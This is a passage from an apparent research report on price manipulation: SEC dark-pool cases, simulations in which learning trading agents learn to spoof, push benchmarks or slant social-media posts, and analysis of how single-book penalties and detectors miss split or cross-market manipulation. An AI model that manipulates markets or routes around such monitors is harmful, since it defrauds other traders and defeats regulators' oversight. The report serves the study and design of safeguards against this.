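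The SEC counts at least 3,000 instances and $1,115,672 in profits. Cerisano settled without admitting the allegations. According to the SEC (2026), the settlement, which needed court approval, required him to give up the profits and pay $26,472.82 in interest and a penalty of $334,701.60, a total of 1.32 times the alleged gain. If money were the only consequence, a trader could expect to profit from such a scheme as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 76%, but Wang's guilty plea shows that traders can also face criminal charges.

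The technique also works when the hidden order is on an exchange. The SEC described traders who placed large undisplayed options orders on the PHLX exchange in 2011 and 2012, then posted small visible orders on the opposite side. The visible orders changed the best quote and drew others into filling the hidden orders, which earned the traders rebates from the exchange.

Much of the better-known enforcement over dark pools concerns their operators. The SEC (2018) found that Citigroup had assured users of one pool that high-frequency traders could not use it, although two of the pool's most active users could reasonably be considered high-frequency traders. Citigroup and an affiliate had to pay more than $12 million. FA Magazine reports that Investment Technology Group agreed to pay $20.3 million over violations that included a trading desk profiting from knowledge of customers' orders, and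 that UBS paid $14.4 million over poor disclosure. These cases involve broken promises and leaked information, so they provide little evidence of how often traders manipulate midpoints.

### Three conditions that rule out manipulation

Real trades on the exchange can lower a dark price too. *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool* (Klöck, Schied and Sun, 2012) works out when a trader who uses both venues can profit this way. The paper defines price manipulation as a round trip with a negative expected cost, meaning that the trader expects to profit from its own price impact. This definition is used to check whether a model allows something like arbitrage, and it does not depend on intent or law.

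On the exchange, the model uses a standard description of price impact by Almgren and Chriss. Each share bought raises the price permanently by γ, and fast buying adds a temporary rise that depends on its speed. Selling has the opposite effects. The trader also places one dark order at the start and can cancel it later. Matching orders reach the pool at random times and trade at the exchange price, including a fraction κ of the temporary impact at that moment. (This κ has nothing to do with Zhang's.)

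A dark purchase also affects the exchange indirectly. The hidden seller might otherwise have sold on the exchange and pushed the price down. The model counts this missed fall as a cost to the trader, as if the dark purchase had raised the exchange price. The cost depends on α, the fraction of the seller's order that would have gone to the exchange.

Klöck and colleagues prove that manipulation is impossible for every exchange model of this type, and for every time limit, exactly when three conditions hold:

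- Temporary impact on the exchange has no effect on the dark price (κ = 0).
- A dark trade has the same permanent effect on the exchange price as an equal trade on the exchange (α = 1).
- A dark trade of Y shares carries an extra cost of at least γY/2 a share, or γY²/2 in total.

Arden shares can illustrate the second and third conditions, with γ at $0.00001. A trader has a dark order to buy 10,000 shares and sells 20,000 on the exchange, slowly enough to make temporary impact negligible. The exchange price falls from $100 to $99.80, the dark order fills at $99.80, and the trader buys the other 10,000 shares back on the exchange:

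| | All conditions hold | Dark trade has no permanent effect | Dark trade has no extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received for 20,000 shares on the exchange | $1,998,000 | $1,998,000 | $1,998,000 |
| Paid for 10,000 shares in the dark pool | $998,000 | $998,000 | $998,000 |
| Extra cost of the dark trade | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Exchange price after the dark trade | $99.90 | $99.80 | $99.90 |
| Paid for 10,000 shares on the exchange | $999,500 | $998,500 | $999,500 |
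| Profit | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |

Without the permanent effect, the trader pushes the price down with 20,000 shares but back up with only 10,000, so the last purchases are cheap. Without the extra cost, the trader saves the $500 that the permanent impact of buying 10,000 shares on the exchange would have cost.

If the dark price fully reflects temporary impact, manipulation can be profitable even when the second and third conditions hold. Suppose the same dark order is waiting and the trader sells 1,000 shares on the exchange fast enough to lower the price by an extra four cents. Selling that fast costs $40. If the dark order fills during those sales, the trader saves $400 on it, so the attempt is profitable on average if the chance of a fill exceeds 10%. The trader can unwind slowly afterwards. The visible order at $10.02 also moves the midpoint temporarily, but it costs less because it need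 not trade.

Klöck and colleagues consider the conditions unrealistic. They expect real dark prices to reflect some temporary impact, and they doubt that any working pool charges the extra cost the theorem requires. For the 10,000 Arden shares, that cost would be five cents a share, but trading at the midpoint saves only one cent a share compared with crossing the spread.

But a market can violate the conditions without being open to manipulation. Suppose only the extra cost is missing, and trading Arden at 1,000 shares a minute has a temporary impact of one cent, which rises in proportion to speed. Then no round trip of two minutes or less can make an expected profit, because trading that fast costs more than moving the price earns. The theorem is stricter because it covers every form of temporary impact and round trips of any length.

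A trader who starts with shares to sell may gain by buying on the exchange even when no round trip is profitable. In one example, temporary impact on the exchange is the same as before, but dark trades have no permanent effect, dark prices have no temporary impact, and there is no extra cost. If large dark buyers arrive once a minute on average, no round trip makes an expected profit, but a trader with 10,000 Arden shares to sell can expect to receive almost $500 more than the shares' starting value, given enough time. The trader buys on the exchange while their sell order waits in the dark pool, so the next dark buyer pays more. Klöck and colleagues show that the trader cannot beat the starting value without buying on the exchange at some point. A learning agent rewarded for its revenue from selling across both venues would have the same reason to buy.

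### Pinging for hidden orders

Traders use pinging for a different purpose, to detect large hidden orders. They send small orders into a dark pool, and a run of filled sell orders suggests a large hidden buyer. They can then buy on the exchange before that buyer's remaining orders raise the price.

Klöck and colleagues describe a related strategy called fishing. The trader detects a hidden buyer, briefly pushes up the exchange's midpoint price, and then sells to that buyer in the dark pool at the higher price. Their model excludes fishing by allowing dark orders only at the start.

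*Impact of Pinging in Financial Markets* (Rangarajan and Ventre, 2025) simulates pinging in a market with one stock, an exchange and a dark pool that trades at the exchange's midpoint. The market has 110 background traders, 25 of them in the dark pool, plus 20 noise traders. A large institution buys between 100 and 250 units, or roughly 10% to 25% of a typical day's volume, in equal slices over half the day. It sends between 0% and 30% of its order to the dark pool.

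Every ten time steps, the pinging agent sends a one-unit order to the pool, choosing at random whether to buy or sell. If at least 70% of its last ten pings point to a hidden buyer, it buys up to 10 units on the exchange. It does the reverse for a hidden seller. These are fixed rules, so the agent does not learn, although the institution and the pinging agent each choose between strategies. Rangarajan and Ventre ran 100 simulations for each combination and used the average profits to look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone:

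| Units bought | Dark share without a pinging agent | Cost without | Dark share with a pinging agent | Pinging agent's choice | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 0.99% | 30% | Idle | 0.99% |
| 150 | 30% | 1.47% | 20% | Idle | 1.74% |
| 200 | 20% | 2.28% | 20% | Active | 2.71% |
| 250 | 10% | 3.30% | 10% | Active | 3.78% |

Pinging made money when the institution sent enough to the dark pool to leave a reliable signal. For the two largest orders, it added 0.43 and 0.48 percentage points to the institution's cost, measured as a percentage of the value traded. Part of this increase may come from the pinging agent's purchases on the exchange, which raise the midpoint and therefore the price of the institution's dark trades too.

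The result for 150 units is hard to accept as an equilibrium. If the pinging agent stays idle, the institution faces the same market as when there is no pinging agent, and there it did best by sending 30% to the pool. It should therefore switch back from 20% to 30%, which would give the pinging agent a reason to become active again. The reported outcome makes sense if the institution commits to 20% before the pinging agent responds, but that is a different game. The results for 200 and 250 units do not have this problem. All of these results depend on a simulated market that Rangarajan and Ventre say still needs grounding in real data.

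### Safeguards in the pool's design

A minimum trade size makes pinging expensive. If a hidden buyer accepts only trades of 1,000 shares or more, a trader learns nothing from a one-share ping and must sell at least 1,000 shares to detect the buyer. Klöck and colleagues note that many real pools offer this setting and that it helps against fishing. Rangarajan and Ventre also recommend minimum sizes but did not test them.

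A minimum size in the dark pool does little to stop midpoint manipulation, because the order the manipulator profits from is usually large. In the proofs by Klöck and colleagues, the manipulator sets its own minimum, accepting only a match big enough to fill its whole dark order. The visible order is small, but it never enters the pool.

Periodic auctions collect orders for a short interval and then trade them all at one price. Rangarajan and Ventre cite simulations by Liu and colleagues in which a market of this kind resisted spoofing, but those simulations concerned visible markets. If a dark-pool auction calculates its price from the orders submitted to it, a 100-share order on an exchange has no direct effect on the price. But if the auction still uses the exchange midpoint, the manipulator only needs to hold the midpoint down when the auction clears.

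Rangarajan and Ventre also suggest clearing dark trades after a random delay, again without testing it. The manipulator would have to leave the visible order open for longer, which would raise the risk that someone fills it. This could work in a busy stock, where a sell order well below the other offers would attract a buyer within seconds. The delay would have done little against Wang's alleged scheme, because his last sell order on 23 January stayed open for 40 minutes, including the whole time he was buying, before he cancelled it. Averaging the midpoint over a minute would have failed for the same reason.

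A pool could instead leave very small orders out of its midpoint calculation. That would have excluded Wang's 100-share orders, but Cerisano's nine sell orders in the fund averaged more than 600 shares. A higher cut-off would exclude those too, along with many genuine quotes in thinly traded stocks, where the midpoint depends on them most.

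## What learning agents have done in experiments

The traders in those SEC cases chose their own methods, and the simulated pinging agent followed fixed rules. A learning agent starts with only a reward and a set of permitted actions. Experiments can test whether it learns to manipulate prices, but the result depends heavily on the reward and actions the designer chose. An agent that selects a ready-made "spoof" action has discovered less than one that learns to push the price by combining ordinary purchases and sales.

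### A simulated market with a benchmark

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates an order book for one asset, with ten background traders and one manipulator. A session lasts 10,000 time steps, and each trader arrives at random about 50 times. On arrival, a trader withdraws any old order, gets a noisy reading of the asset's value and places a new order to buy or sell one unit. Traders differ in how much they want to own the asset, which gives them a reason to trade. No trader can hold more than ten units, long or short.

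The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the session. Every trade is for one unit, so this is a simple average. The manipulator's payoff is:

payoff = gain from trading + ψ × benchmark

Here ψ is its outside holding, either +40 or −40 units. With +40, it gains 40 for every one-point rise in the benchmark. The background traders have no stake in the benchmark.

In this version, the manipulator follows an order rule that Shearer and colleagues wrote by hand, rather than one it learned. An ordinary trader works out what a unit is worth to it and sets its price to earn a margin of up to 1,000, in a market where the typical price is 100,000. The manipulator calculates its price in the same way, then shifts it in the direction that benefits its holding. With an upward shift of 2,500, it will pay 1,500 to 2,500 more than a unit is worth to it and will sell only for at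 least 2,500 more than that worth, so it buys readily and seldom sells.

The manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The background traders could choose among five strategies that differed in how readily they accepted a visible quote. Shearer and colleagues simulated combinations of these strategies at least 50,000 times each and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. They tested three markets with different levels of volatility and noise, each with both positive and negative holdings. In each setting they found an equilibrium with a shift of 2,500. The largest shift was not the best one, which fits the push formula, in which the cost eventually outgrows the gain.

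Manipulation reduced the manipulator's gain from trading but increased its benchmark payoff by more. Shearer and colleagues explain that the manipulator trades at prices it does not think the asset is worth because the gain on its outside holding more than covers the loss. Without that holding, the same orders would lose money and the manipulator would have no reason to place them.

The background traders gained because the manipulator traded with them on generous terms, so they had no reason to avoid it. But the combined trading gains of all traders in the order book fell, because those terms led others to take positions that did not otherwise suit them.

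Shearer and colleagues also report that total gains rose once they added the benchmark payoff. That total leaves out the counterparty to the benchmark contract. If the counterparty lost as much on the contract as the manipulator gained, the two amounts cancel out, and everyone together was worse off by the fall in trading gains.

The averaging limits what the manipulator can gain by pushing up the price. As a rough calculation, suppose it pays d more than the going price for a unit that it values at the going price. It loses d on the purchase and raises the average of N trades by d/N, which adds 40d/N to the value of its holding. This direct gain exceeds the loss only if the session has fewer than 40 trades. In a busier session, the manipulator also has to change the prices at which other traders deal with each other, for instance by buying up the cheapest offers.

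### From a written rule to a learned strategy

The 2019 experiments provide little evidence about whether learning agents can discover manipulation on their own, because the order rule already shifts prices in the direction that benefits the agent's holding. The equilibrium search only selected the size of the shift.

In a 2022 study, Shearer and Rauterberg added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning. The background traders kept their simple strategies, and the gains and losses followed the same pattern as in 2019.

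This is the most direct evidence that a learning agent will make a push trade. The agent needs a reward that includes the outside holding and trades that can move the benchmark, but it does not need an instruction to manipulate.

The experiment covers only part of what a human manipulator does. The agent is given its outside holding, so it does not have to build the position at a good price before moving the benchmark. Zhang's spot traders, by contrast, chose their own contract positions. An agent trading both the contract and the asset would have to learn to build the position first and then move the benchmark.

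### Spoofing from a menu of actions

An earlier paper, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), models a trader who builds a portfolio of two futures contracts in a rising market. The trader moves on a small grid, going up by buying one contract and right by buying the other. One square is blocked, which represents a contract the trader cannot buy because too few people are selling. The trader can make ordinary trades, do nothing or choose a manipulative version of each trade. A manipulative trade at the blocked square moves the block elsewhere.

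The trader spoofs a contract to buy that same contract, and its actions in one contract don't affect the price of the other, so the two are not linked in a way that would allow manipulation across them. A separate simulation used the S&P 500 and NASDAQ Composite indexes as the two contracts. Their historical prices move together, but the trader still cannot move the price of one by trading the other. The paper mentions a dark pool when explaining pinging, but the model has no second venue with its own orders and prices.

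Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also gave the program the full effects of every action in the spoofing model. The program used value iteration, which calculates the best policy from a known model without trial and error. The model therefore already defined what spoofing was and how it worked, and the program calculated when spoofing was profitable.

When manipulative trades cost the same as honest ones, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares of the grid. From one corner, spoofing shortened the path to the goal from four moves to two. Raising the cost of a manipulative trade from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading the best choice in every square.

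A short calculation comes close to that number. Each move costs 1, and rewards lose 5% of their value for each step of delay. If the goal pays 1 at every step once the trader reaches it, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 on arrival. With c as the cost of a manipulative trade, the two routes are worth:

spoofing: −c − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 = 17.10 − c

honest trading: −1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ × 20 = 12.58

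Spoofing is no longer worthwhile when the fine, c, exceeds 4.52, because the fine then outweighs the value of arriving two moves sooner. The model imposes the fine every time the agent spoofs, as if regulators caught every offence. Making spoofing less reliable was a weaker deterrent. Even when spoofing moved the block only 10% of the time, it remained among the best actions in some squares.

In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea and colleagues (2023) derived conditions under which a learning algorithm would come to spoof a simplified order book. They estimated these conditions from Nasdaq data and found them favourable to spoofing. This connects the theory to a real market better than the grid does, but it concerns only one order book and does not show that any algorithm has learned to spoof there.

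### Learning a profitable round trip from 500 attempts

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, limited an agent to ordinary purchases and sales of one asset. The agent starts and ends each 21-step episode holding none of the asset, so it can expect to profit only from its own effect on the price.

The opportunity arises because price impact grows more slowly than trade size. A purchase of v units permanently raises the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1, so buying ten times as much raises it only 26% more. Many small purchases therefore raise the price much more than one purchase of the same total size. Each trade also carries a temporary cost of 0.0003 × v per unit.

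Suppose the agent buys a units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 20a at the end. The sale price, before temporary costs, is 10.5 price rises above the average purchase price. That gives:

expected profit = 0.021a^1.1 − 0.126a²

The first term is larger when a is below about 0.14. The most profitable size is about 0.07 units a step, which earns about 0.0005. If price impact instead grew in proportion to size, the first term would be 0.021a² and the round trip would lose money at every size.

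Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a trading agent for 500 episodes with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one neural network chooses trades and another estimates the reward they will bring. The agent observed its holding, the time and the price. It learned to buy for 20 steps and then sell.

They compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct form of the price equations but had to estimate their numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. An optimizer then used those estimates to plan a round trip. They also tested two strategies calculated from the true numbers. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths, with volatility measured as the standard deviation of random price changes per step:

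| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer with the true numbers | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Optimizer with estimates from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimizer with estimates from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |

The agent's profit was statistically distinguishable from zero at the two lower volatilities. At a volatility of 0.003, it beat the optimizer that had data from ten times as many orders. The optimizer probably lost heavily because it underestimated the temporary cost, which would lead it to trade far too much.

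The comparison favours the agent in two ways. The agent could try round trips during training, while the conventional method saw only steady purchases. Tsaknaki and colleagues also repeated the conventional method on 100 new samples to average out luck, but did not do the same for the agent.

The highest of the three volatility levels is the realistic one, which Tsaknaki and colleagues based on the daily volatility of Microsoft's shares and the typical duration of a large order. The other two are less than a fifth of that level. At the realistic level, none of the methods made a statistically significant profit.

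The opportunity may still exist at high volatility, because random price changes make the expected profit of a fixed round trip harder to detect but do not change it. If the agent's strategy still earned 0.0005 on average, the study would have needed about 30,000 test runs, rather than 1,000, for that profit to be two standard errors above zero.

The agent also had less to discover than the results suggest. It had to finish with no holding, which forced the final sale. The direction of its trades came from the reward, which the paper gives as price times quantity bought, minus the temporary cost. That formula rewards buying at each step, although buying spends cash. Tsaknaki and colleagues also reversed the sign of the first term, which made the reward match the cash a trader pays and receives, and the agent then learned to trade in the opposite direction. Selling first and buying back later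 is equally profitable in this model. The agent mostly had to learn how much to trade, and it settled on small, steady amounts.

The profit also depends on an unusual price rule, under which a purchase of 0.07 units moves the price about 77% as far as a purchase of one unit. If small orders in a real market moved the price less, splitting up the purchases would achieve less.

### Cycles of buying, pushing and selling

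Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) studied longer campaigns in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. One large institution trades a single stock alongside 20,000 retail traders, who tend to buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. The institution begins with capital equal to a quarter of the value of the freely traded shares. Price impact grows with the square root of net demand, so four times the demand moves the price twice as far.

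A small neural network sets how much the institution buys and sells each day. Zhou and colleagues trained it by evolutionary search, which tries many versions of the network, keeps the more successful ones and varies them again. Like reinforcement learning, this method learns from a score, but it scores each version on its result over the whole run.

The trained institution repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold gradually for 130 and then waited for 28. Over 2,000 trading days it returned 37.7% on average, or about 4% a year. Simple rules that followed or opposed recent price moves all lost money.

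During the push, the institution bought and sold at the same time. This is wash trading, which creates the appearance of demand without changing what the trader owns. The designers had built in its effect on the price, so the network did not discover that either. When they removed that effect without retraining the network, the average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, so the profit did not depend on it.

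The paper's main description gives total return as the only goal, but its supplement mentions a bonus for completing cycles, so it is unclear whether the original reward included the bonus. Zhou and colleagues retrained the network without it and still found 6 to 11 cycles per run, which is good evidence that the bonus did not create the pattern.

The evidence that square-root impact is necessary is weaker. It comes from simplified equations for the price and the institution's holding. In those equations, a steady price becomes a lasting cycle when the institution has enough capital, but not if impact is proportional to demand. However, whether the cycle appears depends on how steeply the price responds when net demand is close to zero, so a steeper proportional rule could produce one too. The paper is also inconsistent about a market with only retail traders and proportional impact, which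 is stable in the abstract but unstable in the analysis.

Profit also doesn't require a lasting cycle. The trained institution made money with capital equal to 1% of the freely traded shares, below the roughly 1.3% at which the equations produce a lasting cycle.

The cycle persists almost unchanged when retail demand is removed from the same equations, so the price formula seems to matter more than the retail traders the institution was supposed to exploit. A real institution needs someone to sell to after it has raised the price. The retail traders in the simulation never learn to stop buying, but real buyers may stop once they recognise the pattern.

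Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, another evolutionary method, found a similar strategy of buying to attract trend-following traders and then selling to them. All three studies suggest that search can find profitable ways to move a price when the simulated market contains them. None involves a second venue or a linked position, so they do not show whether an agent would accept a loss in one market for a gain in another.

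### How much evidence covers several markets

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Each agent traded one coin and could see the average return of the other two. One agent, called the manipulator, received a bonus for trading often. Including several assets does not by itself make an experiment a test of cross-market manipulation.

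Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' trades had no effect on prices, so the manipulator agent could not manipulate the market. They report that this agent had the fewest periods of stress but the longest-lasting ones. Stress here means hours in which the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%, so the result does not measure harm to the market.

The only direct evidence is therefore the Michigan work, which simulates one order book and one manipulator with a single outside holding that it does not trade. None of these experiments includes a learning agent that trades in two linked markets, several agents that share one firm's profit, a dark pool with its own orders, options hedging, or traders built on language models.

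Results from separate experiments make it plausible that an agent could learn to push prices in one market to profit in another. In the Michigan market, an agent gave up trading profit for a gain on a linked position, and in the single-asset experiments, agents found ways to profit from their own price impact. Learning to combine these behaviors may be harder, because an agent that trades both instruments has more actions to explore and may take a loss long before the gain arrives.

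The push formula suggests that an ordinary cash-settled future would be the easier case, because its payoff rises with the first share bought and an agent can improve in small steps. With a threshold contract, an agent would have to try a large enough push at the right moment, or start close enough to the threshold that small purchases noticeably improve its chances.

Small improvements can be hard for a learning agent to detect. Suppose Arden's closing price varies by $1 from day to day for reasons unrelated to the agent's trading. The value of the agent's futures on 100,000 shares then varies by $100,000, while the best push earns $50,000. The agent would need about 16 closes for the average profit from that push to be two standard errors above zero. A cautious push of 10,000 shares earns $9,500 and would need about 440 closes. A larger futures position would not help much, because it increases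 the random gains and losses as well as the profit from the push.

### What simulations leave out

A simulator may run 440 closes in a few seconds. In a live market, 440 daily closes take almost two years and 440 weekly expiries take more than eight, but 440 five-minute settlements take only about a day and a half. An agent learning from live trading is therefore more likely to discover how to push the settlement price in a market that settles often. It would also lose real money on failed attempts, and the firm might stop it before one worked.

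A firm can avoid that cost by training the agent in a simulator first. Whether a learned push then works in a real market depends on how accurately the simulator models price impact, especially between markets. If the simulator's cross-impacts are wrong, an agent could learn the loop through Arden's shares and futures from those errors. Trading it in a real market could then lose money and might still move prices.

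Recorded prices do not react to an agent's orders, so an agent trained on them cannot learn to push prices unless the designer adds a model of price impact. An agent that behaved well in such a test could still learn to push prices if it kept learning while trading live, because its orders would then affect real prices.

Simulations also simplify how other traders respond to manipulation. The Michigan background traders could choose among five strategies, but real dealers can change their quotes in many other ways, refuse to trade or report a suspicious pattern. Competing manipulators may push the same price in opposite directions. These responses could make a learned manipulation strategy less profitable than it was in training. Real markets also have many more linked contracts than any of these simulations, which could give an agent opportunities its designers never thought to include.

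## What a single-book penalty misses

A designer who wants to keep an agent from manipulating prices can charge it for suspicious patterns in its orders. For an agent that trades in one order book, the whole reward might then be:

reward = profit − charges − F × D

Profit is what the agent makes or loses on its trades in that book, and charges are the fees and the spread it pays. D is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the agent's recent orders resemble manipulation, and F is the fine for a score of 1.

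The rewards in two recent papers include the first two terms but nothing like the third. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), the reward is the return on a single asset, minus transaction costs and a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. In *Trading-R1* (2025), a language model makes the trading decisions, and its reward is based on a stock's return relative to the market, minus a cost for each trade.

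### Byrd's spoofing penalty

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) built a penalty of the third kind and tested it in a simulated market for one stock. The market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the waiting orders. Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector, a neural network that takes a trader's last 20 actions as input. The input records only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or the selling side. Byrd left out price and size because they did not improve accuracy. In a test on more than 500,000 sequences, the detector wrongly flagged 36 and missed one.

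A learning agent then took the spoofing program's place. It could buy at once, place a waiting order to buy slightly below the market, sell its holding, cancel its orders, replace them or do nothing. None of these actions is manipulative by itself. Its reward was the profit or loss on each closed position, less a small charge for every request to the exchange. Byrd found that the agent learned to spoof, mostly at the expense of the fast traders.

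Byrd tried two ways of discouraging this. One changes the reward for a profitable sale from r to r(1 − D), so a score of 1 wipes out the profit. The other leaves the reward alone and multiplies the estimated value of each action by 1 − D before the agent chooses, which usually makes flagged actions less likely. The table also includes an agent that could only buy at once, sell or do nothing:

| Agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Fast traders' average daily result |
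|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place or cancel waiting buy orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Penalty on profits | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Flagged actions less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the detector score by at least 90%, and the agents kept about a third of the unrestricted agent's profit. The loss of profit may be larger, because this comparison uses the $61,764 that the unrestricted agent earned with waiting orders of 2,500 shares. It earned $120,997 with orders of 1,500 shares, and the other two agents earned less than a fifth of that.

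Byrd concludes that these agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The evidence that they did not learn to spoof is weak, because the same detector was used to train and evaluate them. They still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the fast traders still lost nearly 50 times as much. The agents may have found an honest use for waiting orders, or they may have found ways to mislead the fast traders that the detector missed. A second detector, built from different examples, could help distinguish these possibilities. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector flags.

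Neither method works well for trades that lose money in the monitored book. The penalty on profits has no effect on losses, and multiplying an action's estimated value by 1 − D, where D is the detector score, can make the agent favor a flagged action. Suppose two actions each have an estimated value of −2, but one has a detector score of 1 and the other a score of 0. The multiplication raises the flagged action's value to zero and leaves the other at −2. Under Byrd's selection rule, the agent would then choose the flagged action about seven times as often as the other.

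Four years later, Tsaknaki and colleagues still listed explicit no-manipulation constraints, and trading across several assets, as subjects for future research.

### When a market maker learns to spoof

Byrd's result comes from one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out more general conditions under which spoofing is a market maker's best strategy. Under those conditions, any algorithm that finds the best strategy in their model would learn to spoof.

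The market maker's reward in each period is its change in wealth minus αq², where q is the number of units it holds and α sets how heavily inventory is penalized. It can place a small or large limit order at the best price on either side, trade at once or do nothing. Spoofing occurs when it places a large order to buy and follows it with an order to sell, or the reverse; the model has no separate "spoof" action.

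The tilt of the order book makes this worthwhile. Cartea and colleagues measure the tilt as the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best offer, divided by their sum. They call a book buy-heavy if the tilt is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3. Other traders buy more when the book is buy-heavy, so a waiting sell order is more likely to trade. For Cisco shares on Nasdaq in April 2023, a sell order at the best offer had a 17.7% chance of trading within five seconds in a buy-heavy book, 10.1% in a neutral one and 6.7% in a sell-heavy one.

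Spoofing is the best strategy in some situations if these conditions hold:

- A sell order is more likely to trade as the book becomes more buy-heavy, and a buy order is more likely to trade as it becomes more sell-heavy.
- Sell orders trade more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one.
- A large order can tilt the book.
- α is within a certain range.

The two conditions on trading probabilities held for all six Nasdaq stocks in the study, over intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second, except that part of the ordering fails by 0.0001 for Tesla at one second, which is probably too small to matter. The tilt condition is an assumption, and in the main model a large order always tilts the book. In an extension where the order sometimes fails to tilt the book, it can fail in at least a fifth of attempts for most of the stocks without changing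 the result. For Cisco and Intel at the shorter intervals, it has to succeed almost every time.

A market maker that strongly dislikes inventory will not spoof, because somebody might trade against the large order. A narrow spread also discourages spoofing by reducing what the market maker earns from waiting orders. But Cartea and colleagues found cases where the market maker wants the large order to trade. It buys at the bid and then has a better chance of selling quickly at the offer, because its own order tilted the book. A penalty on cancelled orders would miss this even within one book.

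Every part of the model (the tilt, the trading probabilities, the inventory and the wealth) comes from one book. A cross-market version would need the probability that a sell order in Arden shares trades when the Arden futures book is buy-heavy. Cartea and colleagues do not estimate such probabilities, but they note that a spoofer can split the sequence between markets so that no single book contains all of it.

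### Three manipulations under one reward

Consider now what the single-book reward does to a settlement push, a loop through two markets and a midpoint move, using the earlier examples and charges of two cents for each unit bought and later sold. In the first two, the reward covers the Arden share book. In the third, it covers the exchange where the trader posts a visible order:

| | Profit in the covered book | Charges there | Likely penalty on order patterns | Gain elsewhere |
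|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement push with 100,000 shares | −$50,000 | $2,000 | None | $100,000 on futures |
| Loop with 100,000 shares and futures on 200,000 | −$40,000 | $2,000 | None | $116,000 on futures, after charges |
| Midpoint move with a 100-share order | $0 | Almost nothing | Small, for one cancelled order | $2,000 saved in the dark pool |

The order-pattern term does not respond to the push or the loop because every order in them is filled. A detector like Byrd's would register 100,000 shares bought in 20 orders as 20 purchases in a row with no cancellations, the same as if each order were for one share. Nobody has run these trades through Byrd's detector, but it was trained on examples in which the spoofer cancels orders.

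The profit term does fall, since both trades lose money in the share book. But a loss only discourages the agent if nothing else in the reward makes up for it. A loss in one market also isn't a useful sign of manipulation, since honest hedging often causes one too.

A second single-book detector for the futures would not expose the loop, because the futures book would show a trader selling at one price and buying back at a lower one, also without cancellations.

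The midpoint move involves a cancelled order, so a penalty could apply to it. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed the $2,000 saved in the dark pool. Market makers routinely cancel orders as prices change, and a fine that large for each cancellation would put an honest one out of business. A detector trained on complete spoofing sequences would avoid that problem, but it would look for a purchase on the exchange after the visible sell order, and here the purchase happens in the dark pool.

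### When the other market is missing from the penalty

Suppose a pension fund and a manipulator each buy 100,000 Arden shares just before the close, using identical orders, but only the manipulator owns futures. If D depends only on orders in the share book, it is the same for both buyers. The manipulator's profit after charges is $48,000, so deterring it takes a fine larger than that, and the pension fund would have to pay the same fine. More training data would not help, because the detector's input doesn't include futures positions.

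A designer can also have all the futures data and still use it only to calculate profit. The reward then becomes:

reward = share profit + futures profit − charges − F × D

Here D still covers only orders for shares. The settlement push now earns −$50,000 + $100,000 − $2,000, or $48,000, and draws no fine. A penalty on spoofing could even encourage the agent to push the settlement price. Suppose the agent can do only one of the two each afternoon, and spoofing would earn it $60,000. It spoofs if there is no penalty, but an expected fine of $20,000 reduces the profit from spoofing to $40,000, so it pushes the settlement price instead.

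In a later experiment, an agent could also move prices through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained the agent to trade a stock and to choose how positive or negative its posts about that stock should be. A language model wrote the posts, and another simulated trader bought or sold according to their mood. The agent was rewarded for the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and Byrd reports that it learned to raise its profit by manipulating the tone of its posts. The simulation did not link the stock to a second market, but a spoofing detector that used only orders would have had no data on the posts, even though their effect on the price counted towards the reward.

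### When different agents make the two trades

A firm can base a penalty on data from both markets and still apply it to each agent separately. If one agent buys Arden shares before the close while another holds the futures, and both learn from their combined profit, each agent's penalty covers only half of the manipulation.

This can also happen with spoofing in a single book. Byrd's detector uses a separate history of 20 actions for each agent. If one agent places the misleading orders and another makes the sale, neither history contains the full sequence.

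Agents may benefit from each other's orders even without a shared reward. Cartea and colleagues simulated two market makers in the same book, each learning from its own reward. In the version based on Cisco shares at half-second intervals, both began with four units to sell. After they learned together, the first completed no spoofing sequences and the second averaged about 15 in 50 steps. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, with the first exploiting the tilt that the second creates. A fine for completed sequences would fall only on the second.

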